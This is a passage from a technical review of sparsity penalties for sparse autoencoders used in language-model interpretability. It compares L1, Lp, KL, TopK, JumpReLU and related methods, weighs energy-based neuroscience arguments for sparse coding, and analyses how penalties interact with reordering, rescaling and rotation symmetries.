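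An Lp penalty adds λ Σ |zᵢ|ᵖ to the loss. This equals the L1 penalty at p = 1 and approaches λ times the number of nonzero activations as p falls towards zero. The penalty on an activation of 0.1 is a tenth of the penalty on an activation of 1 when p = 1, and 79% of it when p = 0.1. Lowering p also shrinks large activations less. With a = 1, λ = 0.3 and the error (a − z)²/2, the best z rises from 0.7 at p = 1 to about 0.84 at p = 0.5.

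A low p can trap the optimisation in a poor local minimum. With a = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the cost has local minima at z = 0.34, where it is 0.21, and at zero, where it is 0.18. Gradient descent starting from 0.6 stops at 0.34, even though the cost is lower at zero. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that training with a low p from the start tended to get stuck in this way. Its method, p-annealing, starts at p = 1 and gradually lowers p, adjusting λ because the scale of the penalty changes with p. This makes training less likely to end in a poor minimum but doesn't rule it out.

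Training with p-annealing produces an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. When Brzozowski and Chung tested it on Pythia 160M, only about 73% of units stayed alive with p-annealing alone, but almost all did when they added their alignment constraint. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the idea beyond activations. It breaks a model's weights into components and lowers p from 2.0 to 0.4 over training.

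### Controlling how often a unit is active

An older penalty acts on each unit's average activity over many inputs. For sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, *Representation Learning* (2012) gives it as

−ρ log h̄ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − h̄) + constant

Here h̄ is the unit's average output and ρ is a target such as 0.05. With the right constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is lowest at h̄ = ρ and grows without limit as h̄ approaches 0 or 1, so it discourages dead units as well as overactive ones. L1, by contrast, always favours less activity. The review noted that few papers on sparse autoencoders used L1 at the time, and that nobody had clearly compared the options.

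The KL penalty controls lifetime sparsity, but only loosely. A unit that outputs 1 on one input in twenty and 0 on the rest has the same average activation, 0.05, as a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input. The penalty also allows many units to be active on the same input, as long as their activations are low on others.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each unit is active, which avoids shrinking its output. Gradient descent trains the weights on reconstruction error alone, and a separate rule adjusts the biases every 50 steps. The rule lowers a unit's bias if the unit is active more often than its target, and raises it if the unit is almost never active. Ten groups of units have targets from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%, to allow for both common and rare features. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method reconstructed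 about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and better than L1.

### How the methods compare

The table below includes convexity, which here applies to finding the best code for a fixed dictionary. In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The problem is convex with an L1 penalty but not with a limit on the number of active units. For example, a limit of one active unit allows the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, which has two. Convexity does not guarantee that the best code is unique, and learning the encoder and the dictionary together is not convex under any of these methods.

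| Method | Charges for | Active units set directly? | Convex for a fixed dictionary? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Size | No | Yes | Shrinks active units |
| KL | Average activity away from ρ | No | Yes, over all inputs jointly | Allows constant low activity |
| L0 with JumpReLU | Count | Only with a target in the loss | No | Thresholds need approximate gradients |
| TopK | Nothing; caps the count | Yes, per input | No | Same budget for every input |
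| BatchTopK | Nothing; caps the batch's count | Yes, on average | No | Needs a substitute threshold after training |
| Gated | Size of gate values only | No | No | Extra loss and computation |
| Lp, p < 1 | Between size and count | No | No | Local minima |

Direct control of L0, the average number of active latents, is a practical advantage. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the L0 of an L1 autoencoder from 6.75 to 150.69, while BatchTopK autoencoders set to 16 and 32 reached 16.04 and 32.12. Bussmann and colleagues criticized JumpReLU for lacking this control, but newer training methods have largely removed the difference. *Jumping Ahead* had already suggested replacing the L0 penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)², and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU autoencoders to L0 targets of 80 and 160. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a controller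 that adjusts the penalty during training for both L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders. An autoencoder that meets its L0 target can still learn wrong features if the target is badly chosen.

L1 has generally come last in recent comparisons of reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark of SAEs on language models, found clear differences at an L0 below 100. BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated encoders, p-annealing and finally plain ReLU with L1. Between 100 and 500, most of the methods performed about equally, but p-annealing and L1 still did worse. The order also depends on the measure. Gated encoders preserved more of the language model's performance than p-annealing, but did worse on absorption, a fault in which a unit for a general feature fails to activate because a more specific unit activates instead.

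BatchTopK and JumpReLU are now the usual baselines. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better on both models they tested. On Gemma 2 2B, however, only at k = 16 did it disturb the model's predictions less than JumpReLU. *SynthSAEBench*, which uses artificial data with known features, found the two roughly equal in reconstruction and unit quality.

Some recent methods make the budget more flexible or bring back penalties in a form meant to avoid shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold set separately for each input, so the number of active units can vary and k doesn't have to be preset. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds one of two penalties to TopK. One is an L1 penalty on only the activations that TopK discards, which in the four-unit example would be 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. The other is the L1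 total divided by the square root of the sum of squares. Doubling every activation leaves this ratio unchanged, so the penalty favours concentrated codes without favouring small ones.

However, better reconstruction at a given L0 does not mean a better match to the real features. In *SynthSAEBench*, the best match came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, but their reconstruction was poor. *SAEBench* found a similar pattern in language models, where Matryoshka autoencoders led on several tests of whether units separate concepts cleanly but reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK.

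## The comparison with the energy cost of neural activity

Researchers often defend sparsity penalties by comparing them with the brain, where firing uses energy and most neurons are inactive at any moment. The comparison gives a reason to keep total activity low, but a much weaker reason to prefer one sparse code over another.

### The argument from energy

A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses during which sodium ions enter the cell and potassium ions leave. Pumps in the membrane then move the ions back, using ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. Attwell and Laughlin published the classic estimate of this energy use in rat cortex in 2001. According to the review *Synapses*, they assumed that neurons fire four spikes per second on average. They attributed 47% of energy use to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes set off in receiving neurons, and 13% to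 the resting potential, the voltage a cell maintains whether or not it fires.

The brain's energy supply is also limited. According to *The restless brain*, the human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimated glucose use per neuron in six species of rodents and primates and found that it varied by only 40%. Neurons in larger brains apparently do not get more energy each.

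*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) compares the energy used by each spike with the energy available to the human cortex. Human neurons are larger than rat neurons and have more synapses, so Lennie scaled up the rat figures and estimated that each spike uses 2.2 billion ATP molecules. AI Impacts, a research project, reproduces the rest of the arithmetic. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons and 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute for its ion pumps, enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If active neurons fired 50 times a second and all others stayed silent, about 0.3% of neurons could be active at once. Lennie concluded that the energy supply limits this share to well under 1%.

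A much higher figure, 15%, comes from Attwell and Laughlin's paper. It is better read as a prediction that codes with at most 15% of neurons active would save energy, although *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) presents both figures as limits set by the energy supply.

A limited supply would by itself favour complete silence, which conveys nothing. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy efficient neural codes*, therefore asked which level of activity conveys the most information per unit of energy. Suppose that in each short interval a neuron fires with probability p, and that an interval with a spike costs r times as much as a silent one. The neuron can convey at most

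H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per interval, at an average cost of 1 + (r − 1)p. The ratio of the two is highest when p = (1 − p)ʳ. If spikes cost nothing extra (r = 1), the best p is 50%. It falls to about 16% at r = 10 and 3% at r = 100.

The best p never reaches zero, because a silent neuron still uses energy and would convey more information if it sometimes fired. The best p therefore depends on which energy uses are counted as fixed. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* includes the energy needed to maintain glial cells, which support neurons but do not spike. Adding fixed energy use like this lowers r and makes denser codes more efficient.

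### Later revisions to the budget

Later work lowered the estimated energy use per spike in rodents from 384 million ATP molecules to the 119 million that *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* quotes. The earlier figure was higher because Attwell and Laughlin had assumed, drawing on the giant axons of squid, that four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters during a spike. Vertebrate axons are more efficient, and *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the actual entry at only 25% above the minimum.

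*The Energy Homeostasis Principle* describes a revised energy budget in which synapses use the largest share. At four spikes per second, currents in receiving neurons account for about 50% of energy use, spikes for 22%, and the resting potential for 20%. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that early budgets underestimated the energy synapses use because they assumed too low a probability that a spike releases neurotransmitter. These corrections probably raise Lennie's ceiling, but by less than the drop in the energy needed to produce a spike would imply, because each spike also triggers synaptic currents.

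A good part of the brain's energy use has little to do with signalling. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, estimated that only about half is directly related to information processing. They blocked other processes one at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and found that rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton and making lipids were major uses of energy. Other estimates of the signalling share run as high as four-fifths. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% over its resting level. So although firing uses a lot of energy, a sparser response to one stimulus saves only a small fraction of the brain's total.

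### Olshausen and Field's sparseness cost

The best-known result on sparse coding in the brain did not start from an energy budget. Olshausen and Field (1996, 1997) trained a model on small patches of natural photographs, describing each patch x as a weighted sum of atoms plus noise. Perrinet (2015), in *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, gives their cost as

‖x − Dz‖²/(2s²) + β Σ log(1 + zᵢ²/σ²)

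where s² is the variance of the noise, β sets the strength of the sparseness cost and σ sets its scale. Training alternated between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, gradient descent found a code for each patch. With the code fixed, each atom then moved by a small multiple of zᵢ(x − Dz), which is also how gradient descent moves an SAE's atoms.

Another rule adjusted the lengths of the atoms to keep the units' activations about equally variable. Perrinet (2010) explains in *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations* that without such a control, the first units to learn something useful become more likely to be active again and keep learning at the expense of the others.

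The trained atoms looked like short edges, each at one position, one angle and one range of scales. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) have similar receptive fields, which are the patterns of light that drive them. The model had received no information about V1, so the match suggested that the visual system might be similarly adapted to the statistics of natural images.

The main justification for the sparseness cost was statistical, like the argument linking an L1 penalty to a Laplace distribution. If a few causes out of many produce each image, a good code should recover those few. Perrinet also interprets the two terms of the cost together as the number of bits needed to describe the image.

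Ramos and colleagues collect other reasons for sparse activity that don't depend on energy. One comes from a simple model of associative memory, which stores pairs of patterns by strengthening connections between units that are active together. The network stores the most patterns when about log₂ n of its n units are active, or about 20 units in a network of a million.

The logarithmic penalty would be a poor measure of energy. With σ = 1, doubling an activation from 10 to 20 raises the penalty by only 30%, whereas a neuron that doubles its firing rate uses twice as much energy on spikes. The activations can also be negative, unlike firing rates.

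### Which penalty matches which cost

If a unit's activation stands for a firing rate, L1 corresponds to the total number of spikes and L0 to the number of active cells. The two can disagree, and a squared penalty disagrees with both:

| Response | Total spikes (L1) | Active cells (L0) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron fires six spikes | 6 | 1 | 36 |
| Six neurons fire one spike each | 6 | 6 | 6 |

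The spikes themselves use the same amount of ATP in both rows, so L1 matches their energy use most closely. But this also means that the energy used by spikes gives no reason to concentrate activity in a few cells. L0 favours the first response, and a squared penalty favours the second.

Perrinet's argument for L0 is based on information. Over short periods, a neuron's switch from silence to activity matters far more than a gradual change in its rate. If an active neuron conveys at most λ bits, then λ times the number of active neurons is an upper limit on the number of bits in the representation. This is a sensible way to count bits, but it leaves out the ATP that an already active neuron uses for each further spike.

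Neither the L1 nor the L0 penalty reflects the energy neurons use at rest. A neuron uses energy to maintain its resting potential whether or not it fires, so this part of the brain's energy use depends on how many neurons there are. Units that stay at zero add nothing to either penalty, so an SAE can have millions of them without increasing it, whereas a brain would need energy to maintain every added neuron.

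Energy use at synapses is closer to an L1 penalty but still differs from it. A spike sets off currents at each synapse that releases neurotransmitter, so a neuron with many outgoing connections uses more energy per spike than one with few, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty weights all units equally. Receiving neurons also use energy on these currents, even if they never fire. Some firing may also serve other purposes. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) notes that a steady background firing rate may protect cells from a build-up of ions, though it makes them somewhat less energy efficient.

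### Comparisons with visual cortex

*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) tested which penalty gives the most V1-like model. The study trained dictionaries on patches from 137 natural images, using soft thresholding for L1 and three alternatives closer to L0: hard thresholding, a penalty on the square root of each activation, and CEL0, a continuous penalty designed to have the same best solutions as L0.

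All four methods produced some units tuned to edges at particular angles. When the codes were sparse enough, the units also varied in how narrowly they were tuned, as V1 cells do in cats and macaques. L1 reached that level of sparsity only with much worse reconstruction. At equal sparsity, it needed ten times as many units as CEL0 to reconstruct the images equally well. Rentzeperis and colleagues conclude that V1 uses something closer to L0.

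This evidence is indirect because it compares learned atoms with general properties of recorded receptive fields. Part of L1's disadvantage also comes from the shrinkage it causes in any application. V1 has about a hundred times as many neurons as inputs, which might suggest that it could tolerate an inefficient penalty, but Rentzeperis and colleagues reply that V1 divides its neurons among many tasks, so far fewer are available for each. Even if they are right, the result doesn't support the energy argument, because L1 is the penalty that tracks the energy used by spikes, and it fits worse.

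There is also evidence that the visual cortex does not actively make its responses sparser. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, analysed responses to natural films in ferrets of different ages, and in rats both awake and under anaesthesia. Sparseness fell as the ferrets gained visual experience and rose when the rats were anaesthetised. If the cortex learned to maximise sparseness, sparseness should have risen with age. Cortical responses may still be sparse in absolute terms, to save energy or for other reasons.

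### From cheap codes to one factor per unit

The strongest modern version of the energy argument is an attempt to show that efficiency makes individual units meaningful. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) start from factors that vary independently in the world, such as an animal's position and the location of an object. They ask when the code that uses the least energy has each neuron represent at most one factor. They measure energy as the average sum of squared activations, which is neither L1 nor L0.

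A squared penalty cannot separate factors by itself, because rotating a code leaves the sum of squares unchanged. It separates them when combined with the rule that firing rates cannot be negative. Suppose two independent factors e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1, and one neuron computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Its lowest value is −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay non-negative, which adds 1.4² = 1.96 to its average squared activity. Two separate neurons, one for 0.8e₁ and one for 0.6e₂, need biases of 0.8 and 0.6, which add 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 in total. The energy from variation is the same in both cases, so the separate neurons use less energy overall.

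The first theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the factors are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and the same symmetric range, and that the code is a linear function of the factors with a fixed total variance. Under these assumptions, a non-negative code uses the least energy if and only if each neuron encodes at most one factor.

The second theorem covers a network that receives only a mixture x = De of the factors. It assumes that the columns of D are orthogonal and equal in length, the read-out weights have a fixed overall size, the reconstruction is exact, and there are at least as many input dimensions as neurons. SAEs for language models break several of these conditions, since they have more units than input dimensions and are used to find features whose directions overlap.

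The published version of the second theorem was wrong because it did not require the code to be a linear function of the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error. The corrected paper gives a counterexample with four ReLU units a quarter-turn apart, the arrangement from the start of this report, turned 45 degrees from the factors so that every unit responds to both. Yet for factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size. A ReLU unit needs no bias to stay non-negative, so mixing no longer requires the extra energy it did in a linear code. Whittington and colleagues still found separated factors in trained nonlinear networks, but their theorems do not explain those results.

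Unlike the squared penalty, an L1 penalty on activity did not separate six independent factors in simulations by Whittington and colleagues, at any strength they tried. The example with four ReLU units shows why. For two factors spread evenly over a square, the average L1 is 1.00 when the units line up with the factors and 0.94 when they are turned by 45 degrees, so the mixed code has a slightly lower penalty.

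The result reverses if only one factor is nonzero at a time. The rotated code's L1 penalty is then 1.41 times that of the aligned one. Consistent with this, an L1 penalty did separate the data in a second simulation, where only one of six categories could be present at a time. Features in language models may be closer to this second case, since most are absent from any given text, but then much of the separation would come from the pattern of the data rather than from the penalty.

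Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with a weaker condition. They studied linear autoencoders with non-negative codes and exact reconstruction, and minimised the squared activations plus a squared penalty on the weights. Let s be the list of factors, each shifted to have mean zero and given the sign that puts its minimum no further from zero than its maximum. Every neuron in the cheapest code carries at most one factor if and only if

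(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every way w of mixing two or more factors, where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the data. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side adds up the squared biases of separate neurons.

The condition depends heavily on which extreme values occur together. If two factors take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, a neuron computing s₁ + s₂ needs a bias of 2, and its energy (average squared activity) is 6. Separate neurons for s₁ and s₂ have a total energy of 4. If the values are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the two factors never reach their minima together. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of only 1 and uses less energy than the separate pair, 2 compared with 3. The factors are uncorrelated in both datasets.

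Correlated factors can therefore still get separate neurons if all combinations of their extremes occur. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed. This result assumes exact reconstruction. When the network was allowed some error and one of four corners had a probability of only 1%, it ignored that corner and mixed the factors.

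They also applied the condition to two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In one experiment, the possible reward sites stayed fixed during a day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, sessions with fixed rewards alternated with random foraging, so any position could occur with any reward location, and the cells kept a purely spatial code. Simulated networks behaved the same way, mixing position and reward only when every environment had fixed reward sites. The theory accounts for both findings, but the experiments came first, and the theory has not yet predicted a new finding.

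The range result also holds for other penalties that raise activations to a power greater than 1, but L1 uses a power of exactly 1. In the four-corner example, the mixed neuron has an average activation of 2, and the average activations of the two separate neurons add up to 2, so L1 penalizes both arrangements equally. This argument therefore gives no unique answer for L1, the penalty that best matches the energy used by spikes.

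### No fixed price for an activation

The amount of ATP a spike uses depends on the size of the cell, its ion channels and its synapses. In an autoencoder, a researcher chooses the penalty weight λ, and the network can lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its activations and lengthening its dictionary atoms, unless the atoms' lengths are fixed. The computer's energy use doesn't provide a physical basis for λ, because an ordinary matrix multiplication takes the same number of operations whether the activations are large, small or zero.

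Even a fixed energy penalty need not determine a single code. Whittington and colleagues prove that no non-negative code with read-out weights of the same size can have a squared energy below the 2/3 of their rotated ReLU units. These four units have that energy at every angle, including the one at which each unit responds to a single factor, so all of these equally accurate codes have the lowest possible energy. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth likewise found that networks trained with an energy-like penalty on ring-shaped data could learn sparse codes that kept drifting.

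*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a condition under which efficiency does determine the individual units. For a family of efficient coding problems, the optimisation can be written in terms of the dot products between the codes for every pair of inputs. The optimal dot products then determine how each neuron responds, but only if the neurons' responses differ enough from one another.

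## Symmetries of the network: reordering, rescaling and rotation

When two networks reconstruct the data equally well, their training losses can differ only in the penalty's average over the data. So if a symmetry leaves the reconstructions unchanged, a penalty can remove it only if applying the symmetry changes that average.

It is not enough for the penalty to change on individual inputs, because increases on some can cancel decreases on others. Even if the total penalty changes, it may be lower for the wrong network, or so slightly lower for the right one that gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it.

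### Reordering

Reordering the units does not affect the reconstructions, and L1, L0 and TopK do not depend on a unit's position in the list, so all 24 orders of four units have the same loss. Two training runs can therefore produce the same units in different orders, and anyone comparing the runs has to match the units first.

Only a rule that treats units differently can fix their order. The frequency targets of Chen and colleagues partly fix it, since swapping two units from groups with different targets changes how the rule adjusts them, but swapping two units within a group still changes nothing.

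### Rescaling

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If a unit's encoder weights and bias shrink to a tenth and its atom grows tenfold, its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same, but its L1 penalty falls to a tenth. For example, a unit with activation 3 and atom (1, 0) contributes (3, 0), and so does one with activation 0.3 and atom (10, 0).

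L1 passes the invariance test here, but the result is useless because no scale minimizes the penalty. A second rescaling cuts the penalty to a hundredth, and repeatedly rescaling every unit could bring it arbitrarily close to zero without silencing any of them. L0 avoids this problem because activations of 3 and 0.3 both count as one active unit. A TopK encoder allows a common rescaling of all units, but shrinking only some of them would change which ones rank in the top k.

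One fix is to keep every atom at length one, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* did. The usual procedure rescales the atoms to that length after each gradient step, and Brzozowski and Chung point out that this needs careful coordination with Adam, the standard optimiser.

The other cure is Anthropic's 2024 penalty, which weights each activation by its atom's length:

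λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

In the example, 3 × 1 and 0.3 × 10 give the same penalty. The network can still rescale its units, but doing so no longer lowers the penalty. Anthropic considered this switch from unit-length atoms the most important change in its training recipe. To make activations comparable after training, it multiplied each unit's encoder weights and bias by ‖dᵢ‖ and divided its atom by ‖dᵢ‖. In 2025, Anthropic described a penalty that keeps the weighting but applies it inside a function that levels off, tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖). This is 0.38 when the weighted activation is 0.1 and above 0.99 when it is 1, so the penalty roughly counts active units.

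Aligned training does not replace either fix. Dividing w by 10 and multiplying d by 10 leaves w·d unchanged, so a constraint on that dot product cannot determine the scale of either vector. Brzozowski and Chung therefore also use the weighted penalty.

### Rotation in linear autoencoders

The weights of an autoencoder without a ReLU can change in far more ways without affecting its reconstruction. Without biases, its code is z = Wx and its reconstruction is DWx. For any invertible matrix G, the encoder GW and the decoder DG⁻¹ give the same reconstruction, because G⁻¹ cancels G. With 20 units, G has 400 entries, none of which affect the reconstruction error. The units can be any linearly independent mixtures of the leading principal components.

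In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) worked out how penalties on the squared weights reduce this freedom. The smallest case has one input dimension and one unit, with encoder weight w and decoder weight d. Reconstruction is perfect whenever wd = 1, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally good. Adding λ(w² + d²) to the loss favours equal weights. With λ = 1 and a total squared input of 4, the best weights are w = d = 0.87 or w = d = −0.87. A penalty on the product, λ(wd)², lowers the best value of wd to 0.8 but leaves every pair with that product equally good, since rescaling does not change wd.

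With more units, a squared penalty on the encoder and decoder removes stretching and skewing in the same way. It does not remove rotations and reflections, because they leave the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged. Kunin and colleagues proved that these are the only symmetries that remain, and that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every point where the gradient is zero. Of the 400 free numbers for 20 units, 190 remain, one for each pair of units that a rotation can mix.

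Kunin and colleagues began the study after another researcher reported a theorem, backed by experiments, that a standard matrix decomposition of a trained linear autoencoder's decoder recovers the principal directions. They looked at the code and found that the training included a squared weight penalty, as is common practice. The penalty explained the experiments, and the researcher withdrew the theorem, which had omitted it. The decomposition works because it undoes the remaining rotation after training, but the units themselves still hold rotated mixtures of these directions.

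Unequal penalties can remove the rotation during training. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) gives each unit its own penalty weight, λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. The loss is then lowest when the most lightly penalised unit aligns with the direction of greatest variance, the next with the direction of second greatest variance, and so on. If the largest weight is smaller than the variance of the k-th component, the units match the principal components in order at every local minimum, apart from their signs.

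The "eventually" in the title refers to how slowly training finds the right rotation of the code. Suppose two directions have variances 4 and 2, and the penalty weights are 0.1 and 0.2. Including the second direction cuts its share of the loss from 2 to 0.38, so gradient descent learns it quickly. But once the network has learned both, rotating the code by 90 degrees, so that each unit encodes the other's direction, raises the loss by only 0.015. Bao and colleagues describe the loss surface as a narrow, nearly circular valley. Gradient descent soon reaches the valley floor and then moves slowly along it, while the training loss barely changes.

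The problem grows with the number of units. On artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, networks with large hidden layers failed to come close to the principal components within 50,000 passes through the data, even with Adam. Nested dropout removes all units after a randomly chosen position, which makes the early ones matter most. A version without the randomness also scaled badly. Changing the update rule worked: each step adds a small rotation, computed from the correlations between units, that does not affect the reconstruction. No penalty could have produced this rotation, because it is not the gradient of any loss.

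### What a ReLU already removes

Rotating a code usually produces negative numbers, which a ReLU unit cannot output. A clockwise turn of 45 degrees would change the code (3, 0) to (2.12, −2.12). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) looked for matrices that can pass through a nonlinearity, meaning that applying the matrix before it always has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix after it. Every invertible matrix qualifies when there is no nonlinearity, but with a ReLU the matrix can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same two groups of symmetries for fully connected ReLU networks.

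Godfrey and colleagues tested the difference on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In another experiment, they rotated the axes of a layer in the image network ResNet-50 and measured the share of new axes that were interpretable. Rotation lowered this share when the layer ended in a ReLU, but not in two networks without an activation function there. So a ReLU can give individual units a special status even without a sparsity penalty.

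The result covers only symmetries that hold for all weights, and rotation can still be a symmetry for particular weights. For example, if a group of units has biases large enough to keep them active on every input, the units are effectively linear. Something similar may explain why nonlinear autoencoders do not always settle on particular directions. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt (2022) studied networks with fewer units than input dimensions. The error fell in steps as the networks picked up one principal component after another, but at each stage they had learned a rotation of the leading components. The networks recovered the components themselves only when trained with a rule that treated the units differently from one another.

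Units that point in opposite directions are another exception. For any number u, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so a pair of opposed units transmits u without loss. The four units a quarter-turn apart form two such pairs, so the ReLU does not determine their overall angle, and a penalty would have to set it.

### L1 against rotation

An opposed pair of units contributes ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u| to the L1 penalty, where u is the input's coordinate along the pair's axis. The four-unit network has two such pairs, so its penalty on an input is |u| + |v|, where v is the coordinate along the second axis.

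Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, generate the inputs, one along each true axis. Each source is nonzero with probability p, taking the value +1 or −1, and is 0 otherwise. If the network's axes rotate by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and their L1 norm changes as follows.

| Active sources | Probability | L1 on the true axes | L1 after a 45-degree turn |
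|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2p(1 − p) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | p² | 2 | 1.41 |

Rotating the axes raises the penalty when one source is active, because two units then represent it instead of one. It lowers the penalty when both are active, because either the sum or the difference of the sources is zero, so only one unit is active. The average penalty is 2p on the true axes and √2·p(2 − p) on the rotated ones.

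At p = 0.1, the average L1 penalty is 0.20 on the true axes and 0.27 on the turned ones, so minimizing L1 selects the true axes. The two penalties are equal at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Above that, the turned axes have the lower penalty. At p = 0.8, for example, the averages are 1.60 on the true axes and 1.36 on the turned ones. A network that uses the turned axes still reconstructs the input perfectly, but every unit responds to both sources. Penalizing the number of active units (L0) has the same problem at a higher threshold. The average L0 is 2p on the true axes and 4p − 3p² on the turned ones, so the turned axes have the lower penalty once p exceeds two-thirds.

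For a turn of θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the average L1 is

2p[cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ]

This rises from θ = 0 to a peak where tan θ = 1 − p, then falls towards 45 degrees. The true axes and the axes rotated by 45 degrees are therefore both local minima for every p between 0 and 1, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting angle. At p = 0.1 the peak is at 42 degrees, so a random start leads to the true axes 93% of the time. At p = 0.8 the peak is at 11 degrees, and only a quarter of random starts lead there. In this example, sparse data give the true axes the lowest penalty and also make them easier to find.

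Theorems about larger dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions point the same way. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) asked when the dictionary that generated the data is a local minimum of the L1 criterion. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning*, found a condition that is sufficient and almost necessary when the nonzero activations are Gaussian. Suppose there are K atoms, of which s are active on each input, and no two atoms have a dot product above μ in absolute value. As *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) reports their result, the true dictionary is a local minimum if

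μ < (K − s) / (√s (K − 1))

With 100 atoms, the dot products can be as large as 0.48 when 4 atoms are active at a time, but only 0.07 when 50 are active. Atoms at right angles satisfy the condition for any s below K, just as the true axes in the two-source example are a local minimum for any p below 1. But a local minimum may not be the lowest one, so these results do not guarantee that training from a random start finds the true dictionary.

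### Gaussian sources

If both sources are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the L1 penalty cannot determine the rotation angle. Every rotated coordinate is again a Gaussian with variance 1, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the average L1 of the two coordinates is about 1.60 at every angle. Rotation can still change the L1 of a single input. For example, (1, 0) has an L1 of 1 on the original axes and 1.41 after a 45-degree turn. These differences cancel exactly when averaged over the whole distribution.

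No other penalty on the activations would do better. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* explains that uncorrelated Gaussian variables with unit variance have the same distribution after any rotation. Any penalty computed from the activations therefore has the same average at every angle.

With unequal variances, the L1 penalty is lower on some axes than on others. For variances of 4 and 1, it averages 2.39 on the principal axes and 2.52 at 45 degrees to them. But this difference comes only from the variances. If the mixing that produced the input also stretched or skewed the sources, the principal axes may not be the directions of the sources, yet the L1 penalty would still be lowest on the principal axes.

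### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, gives a general theory of the difference between Gaussian and other sources. It assumes that the data have the form x = As, where s lists the sources and A is an unknown mixing matrix. According to the review *Independent component analysis*, if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and A is square and invertible, the data determine both A and s except for the order, signs and scales of the sources.

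Many ICA methods first whiten the data, transforming them linearly so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Only a rotation then remains undetermined, as with the squared weight penalties of Kunin and colleagues. The methods then look for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. If the sources are assumed to follow a Laplace distribution, this amounts to minimising the L1 norm. Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, credit Olshausen with showing that this form of ICA is equivalent to sparse coding with an L1 cost.

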